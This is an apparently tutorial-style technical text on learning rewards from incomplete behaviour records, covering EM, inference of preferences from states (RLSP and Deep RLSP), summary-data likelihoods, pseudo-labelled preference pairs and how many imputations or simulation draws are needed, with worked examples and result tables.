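Mai and colleagues tested the method on their 1,832 taxi trajectories. They removed one continuous stretch of random length from each trajectory. At a "missing probability" of 0.4, they removed about 40% of the links between the start and the destination. They repeated this 10 times at each missing probability and scored each learned reward by the log-likelihood it gave to the complete trajectories.

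When the probability of a missing observation was below 0.4, there was no visible difference between summing over the paths that could fill the gaps and ignoring the gaps. Near 0.9, summing gave a clearly higher score and a narrower confidence interval. The rival method, expectation maximization, did worse than ignoring the gaps when the probability was high, because it considered only short paths between the recorded points.

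*Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations* (Mai, Bui and colleagues, 2022) gives exact scores for a similar experiment, using data described as 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, Sweden. The score on complete data is almost identical to the 2019 one, so these are probably the same trips and the results are not independent confirmation. This time the researchers removed links one by one and also tried a more flexible model in which the amount of randomness varies from link to link. The table shows how many points of log-likelihood each method lost compared with estimation from complete data.

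| Links removed | Simple model, exact sum | Simple model, gaps ignored | Flexible model, exact sum | Flexible model, gaps ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 96 | 200 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 3.2 | 366 | 521 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 32.9 | 497 | 522 |

For the simple model, the sum removed about four fifths of the loss at the highest level. But the practical benefit was small, because the 33-point loss was spread over more than 37,000 link choices. A few weights shared by all drivers are easy to estimate even from scattered fragments of their trips.

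The flexible model scored 484 points higher than the simple one on complete data, but lower once 90% of the links were missing. It lost 96 points with only 10% missing, a surprisingly large drop for a model with seven parameters. Its likelihood is generally not concave, so the optimizer may have stopped before finding the reward that maximizes it, even though the sum over paths is exact.

Both experiments removed links at random, so the gaps were ignorable by design. They also scored only the learned reward, so they do not show how accurately the method would reconstruct the missing routes.

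### When only the final state is left

In the most extreme case, the observer has no record of any choice and sees only the state in which the agent left its surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, treat the whole trajectory as one gap. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that a person called Alice acted for T steps before a robot arrived and observed the state s₀. The likelihood of s₀ is the sum over every possible past:

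P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(s₋ₜ, a₋ₜ, …, s₋₁, a₋₁, s₀ | θ), with t = T.

Alice follows the maximum causal entropy model. A forward recursion computes the probability of each state at each step, and a second recursion alongside it accumulates the slope, so the algorithm never has to list every possible past.

In the main example, Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot sees that the vase is intact. If Alice did not care about it, she would probably have broken it while walking around the room, so RLSP infers that she wants it kept intact. The room would look the same whether or not she liked walking on the carpets, so RLSP can infer little about that preference.

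Each crossing that leaves the vase intact adds to the evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose each time she crosses the room, she breaks the vase with probability 0.5 if she does not care about it and 0.05 if she does. After one crossing, an intact vase is 1.9 times as likely if she cares. After five crossings, it is about 25 times as likely.

The researchers added the inferred reward to the robot's stated instructions and tested it in small grid environments. RLSP produced the desired behaviour in five of six tests. In one of the five, the robot had no instructions but inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted it to harvest more. In another, it used up a battery to keep a toy train running because Alice had done the same. Two methods that only penalize change failed both tests.

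RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot walked through it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because some of her possible routes passed nearby.

The result also depends on T. If the robot assumes that Alice acted for less time than she did, it learns little about what she wants. If it assumes a longer time, it still learns what to avoid, but it may conclude that Alice does not want apples much, since she collected only two in 100 steps.

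Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic, including that the robot knows how the environment works and has suitable features to describe it. Small errors in either can cause large errors in the inferred reward. For example, a robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones, but does not know that dust settles by itself, will infer that Alice wants her vases dusty. The robot also assumes that Alice's plans ended when it arrived, so if it arrives the day before she moves house, it may conclude that she likes living among boxes.

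### When there are too many states

The recursions and linear systems need a number for every state. This is practical for thousands of road segments, but each yes-or-no feature can double the number of states, so 30 such features can give more than a billion. A robot whose joints can take any position has infinitely many states. In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, a summary for a general audience, Lindner and Shah (2021) say that considering all possible pasts is intractable in even moderately sized environments.

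*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) therefore samples pasts instead of summing over them. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to predict which action led to a given state, and another to predict the state before that action. Alternating between the two produces a possible past, one step backward at a time. The algorithm then simulates forward from the start of that past, using an agent with the current reward. It raises the reward for features that are more common in the backward simulation and lowers it for those more common in the forward one.

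The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots, giving it a few states sampled from a policy trained on the true reward. They compared it with a much simpler method that ignores the past and rewards states whose features resemble the average features of the observed states. The table shows the average true reward each method earned when given 10 states.

| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Average features |
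|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 |
| Cheetah runs forward | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Cheetah runs backward | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
| Hopper moves forward | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 |

Simulating the past helped greatly with the pendulum, but did worse than ignoring the past when the cheetah ran backward. These states include velocities, so a single snapshot of a running robot shows most of what it is doing. The hopper scores come from a version in which the robot loses points for falling. When a fall ended the run instead, both methods earned less than 5% of the fully trained policy's reward.

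Deep RLSP was more useful for skills that a snapshot describes less well, such as balancing on one leg. It came close to copying that skill from a single state, while the simpler method did not. The researchers judged this by watching videos. They found the backward networks hard to train, and simulated at most 10 steps into the past because errors accumulate with each step. The method handles far more states than exact summation, but only over a short gap.

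More recent work on large problems also relies on approximation. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes Z as the main computational challenge in maximum-entropy IRL and builds on methods that estimate it from sampled trajectories. An observer whose record has gaps must also estimate the sum over completions, which can be harder because a simulated path is useful only if it reaches the next recorded state. In the taxi log above, 77% of paths simulated from the airport would be in the wrong district at 12:30. When the missing items are observations, Benac and colleagues avoid the sum by using a single adjustment per trajectory in place of the whole missing sequence.

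### Records that only summarize a path

Some records contain no individual states or actions, only a fact about the path as a whole. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, ask what the length of someone's commute reveals about the scenery they like. For a summary y, the likelihood is

P(y | θ) = Σ_τ P(y | τ) P(τ | θ).

The first factor is the probability that path τ would produce that summary. The formula also covers ordinary gaps, where the summary is the observed part of the path.

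In Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's main test, an agent walked from the edge of a grid to its centre across different types of terrain. The observer knew only where the agent started and how many steps it took. They calculated the exact likelihood by summing over all plausible paths. This worked on grids of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 squares as long as they left out journeys of more than 12 steps, but it was infeasible on larger grids.

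That limit comes from listing the paths. For a step count, the forward recursion gives the same sum with little computation, as the probability that the agent first reaches the centre at that step. It can also handle a running total, such as a driver's fares, if the state includes the total so far. A count of the different streets the driver used is much harder to handle, because the recursion would have to track which streets those were.

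For summaries without such a shortcut, the paper offers two approximations. The first simulates many paths under a candidate reward and averages the probability that each would produce the recorded summary. If no simulated path could have produced it, the estimate is zero, so the researchers add a small constant. The second, approximate Bayesian computation, favours rewards whose simulated summaries come close to the recorded ones. It works even without an explicit formula for P(y | τ), but the observer has to decide how to measure closeness and how close the summaries must be.

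With 1,000 simulated paths, both approximations recovered the terrain preferences about as accurately as the exact method on the small grids, and they also worked on larger ones. In one example, the step counts revealed the ratio between two terrain weights but left their overall scale uncertain, which a single best estimate would not have shown.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also applied the second approximation to people looking for an item in a computer menu, using only how long each search took. When the item was present, the fitted model predicted an average of 980 milliseconds, against 970 in the data. But it predicted 3.1 eye movements per search, while people made 2.2. An observer who used this model to fill in the missing eye movements would have added too many, even though the model's average search time was close to the recorded one.

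## Alternate between imputing choices and re-estimating the reward

To assign probabilities to the completions using the path sums in the previous section, the observer needs a reward, but the reward is unknown. Expectation maximization (EM) therefore starts from a guessed reward. The observer weights every completion by its probability under the guess, fits a new reward to the weighted record, and repeats with the new reward. Dempster, Laird and Rubin named the method in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (1977).

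In the earlier example, the observer recorded 60 of 100 choices between A and B, and 42 of those 60 were As. If the observer first guesses that the agent takes A half the time, each of the 40 unrecorded choices counts as half an A and half a B. The completed record then has 42 + 20 = 62 As, so the new estimate is 0.62. In the next round, each unrecorded choice counts as 0.62 of an A, which gives 66.8 As.

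| Round | Estimated share of A | Distance from 0.7 | Log-likelihood of the recorded choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.200 | −41.59 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.080 | −37.49 |
| 2 | 0.668 | 0.032 | −36.79 |
| 3 | 0.687 | 0.013 | −36.67 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 0 | −36.65 |

Each round replaces the estimate p with 0.42 + 0.4p, so the error shrinks to 0.4 of its previous size, where 0.4 is the fraction of choices that are missing. The estimate converges to 0.7, which the observer would also get by dropping the gaps, because these gaps contain no evidence. When the observer can also see which gaps left a receipt, the gaps provide about as much information as 19 recorded choices. The fraction of missing information then falls to 0.21, and each round shrinks the error to 0.21 of its previous size.

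A reward with several weights has a separate fraction for each direction in which the weights can move. According to *4.5 Acceleration Methods*, part of an online text on statistical computing, the largest fraction determines the speed of the whole algorithm. A single feature that occurs mainly in the unobserved choices can therefore slow the whole algorithm. It can also mislead an observer who stops once the estimate barely changes, because the remaining error is about m/(1 − m) times the last change, where m is the largest fraction. With 40% missing, the error is about two thirds of the last change, but with 95% missing it is about 19 times as large as that change.

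### Hard imputation over several rounds

Hard imputation follows the same loop but fills each gap with the more likely option. If the first guess is slightly above 0.5, all 40 gaps become As and the estimate rises to 0.82. This is still above 0.5, so the next round fills the gaps the same way and the procedure stops. If the first guess is slightly below 0.5, all 40 gaps become Bs, the estimate falls to 0.42, and the procedure stops.

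The two answers imply opposite preferences. The estimated value difference, multiplied by beta, is 1.52 in favour of A in the first case and 0.32 in favour of B in the second. The recorded choices are about 13 times less probable under a share of 0.82 than under 0.7, and about 15,000 times less probable under 0.42. Checking the fit against the completed record will not reveal a problem, because each estimate matches its own completed record exactly.

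If A's recorded share is 0.7, the answer that favours B exists only when more than two sevenths of the choices are missing. With fewer missing, A keeps its majority even if every gap is filled with B, so the next round switches all the gaps to A. The answer that exaggerates A's share exists however few gaps there are, but it gets closer to 0.7 as their number falls.

It is safe to compute the single most probable completion after the reward estimate has converged. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications* (Bogert, 2016) describes earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues, who ran EM on behaviour driven by several reward functions and divided each trajectory into its most likely segments only after EM had converged. A completion computed this way can illustrate what probably happened without distorting the estimate.

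### Why the likelihood never falls, and where EM stops

Write w(Z) for the weight the observer gives to completion Z, with the weights adding up to 1. For any such weights,

ln P(Y | R) ≥ Σ_Z w(Z) ln [P(Y, Z | R) / w(Z)],

because the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. The two sides are equal when w(Z) is the probability of Z given the record and R. The imputation step chooses exactly these weights for the current reward, so the right-hand side starts out equal to the log-likelihood. Refitting then raises the right-hand side, and the log-likelihood must rise at least as much. Hard imputation puts all the weight on one completion, so the two sides are not equal at the start and the guarantee fails. It also fails if the observer approximates the weights, for example by sampling or by leaving out long paths, as EM did in the taxi experiment.

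EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can still settle on a poor estimate. Suppose a café's till shows one order of A and, for ten separate pairs of days, only whether the customer ordered the same thing on both days. The orders matched in nine pairs. This fits someone who nearly always orders A or someone who nearly always orders B, and the single order of A makes the first about 12 times as likely. If EM starts from an estimate that A makes up 0.5 of the customer's orders, the estimate climbs to 0.95. If it starts from 0.3, the estimate falls to 0.11 and stays there, because any small change from 0.11 would lower the likelihood.

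The original convergence proof by Dempster and colleagues had a flaw. The encyclopedia article *Expectation–maximization algorithm* credits C. F. Jeff Wu with a correct proof in 1983 and describes the method's result as a local maximum. The usual precaution is to run EM from several starting points and compare the likelihoods. Restarts also reveal weights for which the observed choices provide no evidence. If every choice relevant to a weight is missing, the fraction of missing information is 1, and EM leaves that weight at its starting value.

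Data augmentation uses random draws instead of weights. The observer draws a value for each missing choice, then draws a reward from the range that the completed record supports, and repeats. The estimates keep varying, and their spread shows how uncertain the reward is. In the 100-choice example, if all shares of A were equally plausible beforehand, the drawn shares would average 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.058. Treating all 100 choices as observed would give a standard deviation of 0.046.

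### Robots that move out of sight

Bogert, Doshi and their colleagues brought EM to inverse reinforcement learning for robots that lose sight of the agent they are watching. As in the previous section, the weights θ must make the model's average features equal the average over all completions of the record. Bogert writes the latter as

(1/N) Σ_n Σ_Z P(Z | Y_n, θ) φ(Y_n, Z),

where Y_n is the recorded part of trajectory n and N is the number of trajectories. This follows the principle of latent maximum entropy, which Wang and colleagues had developed for models with hidden variables.

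The weights θ now appear on both sides of the equation. The problem is no longer convex, so it can have several solutions, and the trajectory probabilities no longer have a simple formula. Following Wang and colleagues, Bogert restores the usual exponential form by dropping the terms in the derivative that prevent it. EM then computes the average above with the current θ held fixed, solves an ordinary maximum-entropy problem for a new θ, and repeats.

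Bogert proves that, if trajectories have this exponential form, the reward that maximizes the likelihood of the incomplete record also maximizes entropy among the distributions that satisfy the equation. That reward may not be the best solution to the original problem, so he restarts EM from random weights and keeps the solution with the highest entropy. An observer who mainly wants to explain the record would keep the solution with the highest likelihood, which could be different.

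In Bogert's main test, a person sorted balls into two bins while a robot arm's learning system tracked the person's hand. Half of the 24 balls were soft clay, which a hard grip would deform, and half were ping-pong balls. The sensors did not measure grip, so no record of picking up or releasing a ball showed whether the person had chosen a hard or a soft grip. The only clue was that gentle handling took slightly longer on average. Bogert transferred each learned reward to the arm, which then sorted 24 balls.

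| Treatment of the missing grips | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the affected steps | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Match only the features of visible states | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Supply the true grips | 23 | 1 | 0 |

Leaving out the steps that involved gripping removed any incentive for a gentle grip, so the arm used its default hard one. The second method learned to handle one type of clay ball gently but not the other, and was needlessly gentle with one type of ping-pong ball. EM did as well as learning from the true grips. This was one task with 24 balls, but it shows that a weak clue can become useful when it recurs in every trajectory.

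Observations often arrive in batches, and repeating EM on the whole record each time is slow. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead keeps a running average of the features, weighting each batch by its number of trajectories. In a simulated patrol, this method learned about as well as the full method in much less time. However, the running average still includes imputations made under earlier, poorer estimates of the reward.

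Suppose the observer splits the 100 choices into two batches of 50, each with 20 gaps. The recorded choices include 15 As out of 30 in the first batch and 27 out of 30 in the second. The first batch gives an estimate of 0.5, so the observer fills that batch's gaps with 10 As and does not revisit them. After the second batch, the estimate settles at 0.65 instead of 0.7. More batches would reduce the error, and an occasional rerun on the full record would remove it.

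### Sampling the hidden steps

Bogert computed the average over completions by listing them. The forward and backward recursions make this unnecessary for one agent, but the amount of computation rises again when the observer watches several agents whose movements affect each other. If each robot has 20 state-action pairs, two robots have 400 joint pairs and three have 8,000.

Bogert and Doshi, in *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*, therefore use Gibbs sampling. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary completion and redraws one missing item at a time, given the current values of its neighbours. For one robot, the probability of a hidden state s_t is proportional to

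P(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) × P(a_t | s_t) × P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

After many passes, the completions should appear about as often as their probabilities warrant, and the observer averages their features.

Redrawing one missing item at a time can stall when movements are nearly certain. If a robot was at one end of a corridor and two steps later at the other, its position in between cannot change while the positions before and after it stay fixed, even if a different route would fit the whole gap. Redrawing several items as a block helps, but each block takes longer to compute. Bogert and Doshi warn that the sampler may not converge to the right probabilities in robot problems.

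In one experiment, which compared several block sizes, a robot watched two others patrol a corridor and then tried to reach a goal unseen. It had 25 minutes in total and could spend at most 6 of them watching. When little of the patrol was visible, the most accurate method redrew one robot's state and action at one time step as a block. Methods with larger blocks often ran out of time. When the learner could see everything, there were no missing data to fill in, so the EM methods performed about equally.

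In trials with physical robots, success rates were close to those in simulation after 45 and 180 seconds of observation. After 360 seconds, the EM methods did better than in simulation. Bogert and Doshi suggest this was because the simulations had to share computing power, but with only 10 trials per setting, the difference could also be due to chance.

Suresh and Doshi's method, marginal MAP, also sums over completions rather than picking the most probable one. It adds a prior over rewards and searches directly for the most probable reward. Suresh and Doshi compared it with EM on 12 recordings of a person sorting onions, with an average of 4 hidden steps in each and errors in about 30% of observations. A robot then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy. With marginal MAP, 23 of the 25 onions the robot rejected were blemished, compared with 16 of 26 with EM. Marginal MAP was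 also more than ten times faster on this task, though EM was slightly faster on a small grid. The comparison also changed the behaviour model and added a prior, so the gap in accuracy can't be attributed to the optimization method alone.

### Noisy and stray observations

A sensor reading may narrow down a choice without identifying it. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (Bogert, Gui and Doshi, 2022) extends EM to this case by dividing each reading among all the states and actions that could have produced it. The division depends partly on the current reward estimate, so it changes each time the reward is re-estimated.

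Converting each reading to its most likely cause is simpler, but *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (Bogert and Kothe, 2023) shows how this can contradict the readings. Its example has three options and two possible readings. The first and third options each produce the second reading 5% of the time, and the second option produces it 45% of the time. The observer gets the second reading in 10% of cases and knows that the second and third options are equally common, so the true shares of the three options must be 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%.

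Now suppose the observer knows these shares and replaces each reading with the option most likely to have caused it. The first reading is counted as the first option and the second as the second option, giving shares of 90%, 10% and 0%. Those shares would produce the second reading only 9% of the time. Correct weighting would assign 37.5% of each second reading to the first option, 56.25% to the second and 6.25% to the third.

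More data does not remove this error. In the randomly generated problems of Bogert and colleagues, EM improved with more readings until it matched a version given the exact frequency of every reading. The method that used the most likely cause stopped improving at a higher error. They also simulated a radio tower that tracked a fugitive across 11 locations and sometimes missed a signal altogether. Only the method that weighted every reading learned the fugitive's reward accurately at both low and high noise. The older EM method, which filled in missed signals but treated the other readings as exact, stopped improving at a fairly high error.

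Some readings come from distractions, such as another worker in the background, rather than from the agent. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, Bogert and Doshi (2021) infer the source of each reading along with the trajectory. They simulated an agent crossing a grid 20 times, with 40 readings at every step split equally among the agent and a growing number of distractions. Attributing every reading to the agent worked perfectly with no distractions, but the error rose rapidly as they added more. With fairly reliable hints about each reading's source, their method did nearly as well as one that knew the true trajectories, even with 13 distractions. Their method requires a complete list of the possible distractions.

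### When the hidden item is the goal

EM is also used today when every action is recorded but the agent's goal at each moment is not. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) study agents that switch between several reward functions, one for each goal. A small neural network uses the trajectory so far to assign each goal a probability. The imputation step multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of the recorded action under that goal, then rescales the results into weights that add up to 1. The refitting step estimates each goal's reward function separately, counting every action in proportion to its weight for that goal.

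The researchers applied this to ten thirsty mice exploring a maze with 127 locations. With three goals, the method found rewards that matched seeking water, returning home and exploring. It predicted unseen parts of the data better than an earlier model whose memory was limited to a fixed number of steps. The extra memory matters because a mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds, so its goal depended on more than its current position.

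Goal switching also affects how an observer should fill in a missing action. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to seeking water and 0.4 to going home, and a mouse turns left with probability 0.9 under the first goal and 0.2 under the second. A recorded left turn would raise the probability of seeking water to 0.87. If the turn is missing, that probability stays at 0.6, and the chance that the mouse turned left is 0.62. A single reward fitted to the whole trajectory would miss this dependence on the current goal. However, Sheng and colleagues' method requires complete trajectories, and in the maze the network also takes past actions as input, so an observer would have to average over missing actions in that input too.

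### Customers who bought nothing

In 2004 Kalyan Talluri and Garrett van Ryzin applied EM to customers who leave without buying. They divided time into periods so short that at most one customer could arrive in each. A period without a sale then has two possible explanations: nobody came, or someone came and bought nothing. If a customer arrives with probability λ and buys with probability p, the probability that an empty period had a visitor is

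λ(1 − p) / (1 − λp).

The observer adds up these probabilities to estimate the number of visitors, updates λ and p, and repeats.

If the shop always offers the same products, you can't tell from sales alone how many visitors bought nothing, so EM's answer depends on the starting guess. For example, 100 sales in 1,000 periods could come from 100 visitors who each bought something or from 200 visitors of whom half did.

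| Starting guess for λ and p | λ after one round | p after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

In every row λp is 0.1, which matches the sales exactly, so EM has converged and the second round changes nothing. All three answers have the same likelihood, but their estimates of the number of visitors range from 200 to 836.

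Changing the menu can help show whether a shop has few visitors who often buy or many who rarely do. Suppose product A alone sells 100 units in 1,000 periods, and the shop then adds product B, which customers like equally well. If there were 200 visitors and half had bought A, the Boltzmann formula predicts that total sales would rise to only about 133, because half of B's sales would otherwise have gone to A. If there were 1,000 visitors and a tenth had bought A, total sales would rise to about 182. Smaller differences in visitor numbers are hard to detect. With 250 visitors instead of 200, the expected total is 143 instead of 133, and random variation alone is about 11 sales.

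The inference also depends on the formula. If B is nearly identical to A, adding it will win over few of the people who rejected A, so total sales will barely rise and the observer will wrongly conclude that there were few visitors and that most of them bought. The arrival rate must also stay the same when the menu changes, but a well-advertised new product could change it. Gustavo Vulcano, van Ryzin and Richard Ratliff later used EM to estimate what customers would have bought with everything in stock, and relied on the seller's market share to determine the number of visitors. A door counter would also provide that number.

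### Actions inferred from successive states

When a record contains states but no actions, an observer can train an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action from the states before and after it. In 2022 OpenAI researchers trained one on about 2,000 hours of Minecraft play with recorded key presses and mouse movements. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video.

Such labels depend on how often each action occurred in the training data. By Bayes' rule,

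P(a | s, s′) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × P(a | s),

and the last factor comes from whoever produced the training data, who may have behaved differently from the agent. Suppose a robot stands at a door that opens 80% of the time when the robot pushes and 20% of the time when it waits, because other people use the door too. A model trained on equal numbers of pushes and waits gives a push a probability of 0.8 whenever the door opens. If the robot actually pushes only 10% of the time, the right probability is 0.31.

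The door in this example opens 26% of the time, so labelling every opening as a push and everything else as a wait gives the same pushing rate. Using the model's probabilities as weights gives 36%, and EM continues from there. At each step, the observer multiplies the model's probability for each action by the current estimate of how often the agent takes it, divides by the action's frequency in the training data, and rescales the results to sum to one. The estimate falls to 27%, then 22%, and eventually approaches 10%. It moves slowly because whether the door opens is only weak evidence of which action the agent took.

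In 2018, Faraz Torabi, Garrett Warnell and Peter Stone dealt with the mismatch differently. Their learner trained the inverse model on its own experience and used the inferred actions to imitate an expert. In one version, it then gathered new experience with the improved policy and retrained the model, so the training data came to resemble the expert's behaviour. This works only as far as the learner can act in the same environment. The Minecraft researchers could instead rely on people playing the same game, who presumably played more like the people in the videos.

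### Comparisons that nobody judged

Reward models often learn from people's choices between two examples of behaviour. People can judge only a small share of the possible pairs, so the choices for the remaining pairs are missing. A pseudo-label fills in a missing choice with the current model's prediction.

A pseudo-label equal to the model's exact probability adds no information. Suppose the model predicts that a person would prefer A with probability 0.7, and the observer counts the pair as 0.7 of a choice for A. Like the 40 gaps in the 100-choice example, the pair slows the fit but doesn't change the final result. Counting the pair as a full choice for A does change the model, by strengthening its existing prediction.

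A common safeguard is to keep only confident labels, as Jongjin Park and colleagues did in their 2022 SURF method. This limits the damage but does not rule it out. Suppose people judged 100 pairs in which A was one unit better than B on some feature, and preferred A 70 times. The estimated weight on the feature is 0.85. The model then predicts that people will prefer the better option with probability 0.84 when the pair differs by two units, and 0.93 when it differs by three. With a threshold of 0.9, only the three-unit pairs receive labels.

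If the observer adds 100 of these pairs and counts each as a vote for the better option, the weight rises from 0.85 to about 1.23. People would have disagreed with about 7 of the 100 labels, and leaving out those disagreements makes the feature look more important than it is. The model now gives the two-unit pairs a probability of 0.92, so they also pass the threshold and push the weight up further in the next round. The extra pairs help only if they add evidence the current model has not used, such as a known relation between a judged pair and an unjudged one.

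## Decide how many imputed values to draw as data accumulate

An observer who fills gaps with random draws has to choose how many of the missing choices to fill and how many values to draw for each. Advice on the number of draws varies widely because random draws cause different kinds of error in different methods. Textbooks on multiple imputation often suggest 5 to 20 draws, however long the record is. An observer who simulates a likelihood may need thousands, and more as the record grows.

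### How many gaps to fill

In the example of 100 choices between A and B, filling none of the 40 gaps is best, because they contain no evidence. The 60 recorded choices give the estimate a standard error of 0.282. Multiple imputation would raise it to 0.293 with five draws per gap and to 0.285 with twenty. More draws would bring it closer to 0.282, but never below.

Imputation can make an estimate more precise when the record contains other evidence about the missing values. Von Hippel (2016), in *How many imputations do you need?*, gives an example from a survey that followed American schoolchildren. One round lacked 76% of the children's body mass index readings, mostly because the survey measured only a random 30% of the schools that round. Von Hippel's estimate of the average had a standard error of 0.037 using only the recorded values. Imputing the missing values using the same children's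 readings from other rounds reduced it to about 0.022.

Even when other evidence exists, the observer needs no draws if summing exactly over completions is practical, as it is for the taxi log with missing entries. Morimoto (2022), in *The Effect of Sample Size and Missingness on Inference with Missing Data*, argues more generally that maximum likelihood is better than multiple imputation in large samples, because imputation adds noise to an estimate that can be made from the incomplete record alone. In his simulations with 200 to 5,000 observations, maximum likelihood came closer to the results that complete data would have given. But he used 200 imputations, and with that many the random draws add at most 0.5% to the variance, so something else about the imputations must explain most of the difference.

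Morimoto also concludes that, if data are missing at random, the amount of missing data stops mattering once the sample is large enough. This is right in that the estimate still approaches the correct value, but it remains less precise than an estimate from a complete record. If 40% of choices are missing and no other information bears on them, the standard error is 29% larger than with a complete record, whether the record covers a hundred choices or a million.

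### Draws for multiple imputation

Multiple imputation averages the estimates from M completed records. Let V be the variance this average would have with unlimited imputations. Part of V, called B, comes from differences between the estimates from different completed records. The fraction of missing information is f = B/V. Averaging only M estimates adds B/M to the variance, which gives

V + B/M = V(1 + f/M).

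The efficiency relative to unlimited imputations is therefore 1/(1 + f/M). When f is 0.4, 5 imputations give 93% efficiency and 20 give 98%. This calculation is the basis for Donald Rubin's traditional advice that 2 to 10 imputations are usually enough.

Five imputations can still give an unreliable standard error. The observer estimates B from the spread of the M estimates, and a variance calculated from five numbers is very uncertain. Its relative error is about √(2/(M − 1)). Because B makes up a fraction f of the total variance, and the standard error is the square root of that total, the relative error of the standard error is about f/√(2(M − 1)). Setting this equal to a target c and solving for M gives von Hippel's quadratic rule:

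M = 1 + ½ (f/c)².

With f at 0.4 and five imputations, the relative error is 14%. Two observers who separately imputed the same 100-choice record could easily report standard errors of 0.25 and 0.33.

| Fraction of missing information | Efficiency with 5 imputations | Efficiency with 20 | Imputations for a standard error stable to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 99% | 9 |
| 0.4 | 93% | 98% | 33 |
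| 0.6 | 89% | 97% | 73 |
| 0.8 | 86% | 96% | 129 |

Neither formula contains the number of choices in the record. The differences between imputations shrink at the same rate as the standard error, so the same M remains adequate as similar data accumulate. The total number of imputed values still grows, because each gap is filled M times. With M = 33, 40 gaps take 1,320 draws and 4,000 gaps take 132,000.

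A low M can also cause a test to miss real effects. According to *How many imputations?*, a test for a small effect with f at 0.3 had a 73.1% chance of detecting it with five imputations and 78.2% with twenty, compared with 78.4% in theory. The same survey describes a popular rule of thumb that sets M to the percentage of incomplete cases. The rule suits questionnaires better than trajectories. If every taxi trip lacks one easily inferred turn, 100% of the cases are incomplete and the rule sets M to 100, although very little information is missing. f is a better guide, and an observer who reports several reward weights should use the largest f.

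Because f is unknown in advance, von Hippel recommends a small pilot analysis. The observer estimates f from the pilot, calculates a 95% confidence interval for it, and enters the upper limit in the quadratic rule. The interval is symmetric on the log-odds scale:

ln(f/(1 − f)) ± 1.96 √(2/M).

In the survey of schoolchildren, a pilot with five imputations estimated f at 0.39 with an upper limit of 0.69. Von Hippel wanted the standard error to vary by only about 0.001 if someone repeated the imputation, and under the rule, that required 125 imputations. When he repeated the whole procedure 100 times, the final standard errors varied by the intended 0.001, but the recommended number of imputations ranged from 4 to 266 and averaged 97. With 20 pilot imputations, it ranged from 22 to 167 and averaged 62, so the 15 extra pilot imputations reduced the recommended number by an average of 35.

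For each imputation, the observer also needs to draw the reward at random from the range that the record supports before drawing the missing choices. If the observer instead fixes the probability of A at 0.7 throughout, the standard error in the 100-choice example is 0.26 instead of 0.28. Increasing M does not correct this, just as redrawing the missing supermarket prices 1,000 times did not correct for using the wrong distribution.

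### Why a simulated likelihood needs more draws as data accumulate

In simulated maximum likelihood, the observer estimates the probability of each record by averaging over R simulated completions, then sums the logs of these averages over all N records and looks for the reward that maximizes the sum. Taking the log introduces bias, even though each average is correct in expectation.

The taxi log shows why. The probability of getting from the airport to the suburbs in half an hour was 0.232. If a simulation gives a figure that is 0.1 too low, its log falls by 0.56. If the figure is 0.1 too high, its log rises by only 0.36. Errors that cancel in the probability therefore leave the log too low on average. For a true probability P, an estimate P̂ from R draws and a variance of s² per draw,

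E[ln P̂] ≈ ln P − s²/(2RP²).

Each record thus contributes a bias of order 1/R to the log-likelihood. This bias depends on the reward, so it shifts the maximum of the likelihood by an amount of order 1/R. Collecting more records does not remove the shift, because the bias has the same source in every record. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the ratio of the shift to the standard error is of order √N/R. This ratio goes to zero as data accumulate only if R grows faster than √N.

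Lee (1995) analysed this bias in *Asymptotic Bias in Simulated Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Choice Models*. If R grows only in proportion to √N, the bias remains a fixed share of the standard error as the record grows, so confidence intervals never reach their stated coverage. Lee also found that the simulation bias can outweigh the estimator's other small biases unless R grows at least as fast as N. He proposed an adjustment that reduces the bias and found it useful in simulations.

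Suppose an observer has records of N trips from the airport and knows only whether each taxi was in the suburbs half an hour later. The observer simulates R trips for each record, using separate random numbers, and counts how many end in the suburbs. Applying the approximation above to both outcomes shows that the estimated probability is too high by about (1 − 2P)/(2R), or 0.268/R.

| Trips, N | Draws per trip, R | Bias | Standard error | Bias in standard errors | Coverage of a 95% interval |
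|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0027 | 0.0042 | 0.63 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0042 | 0.06 | 95% |
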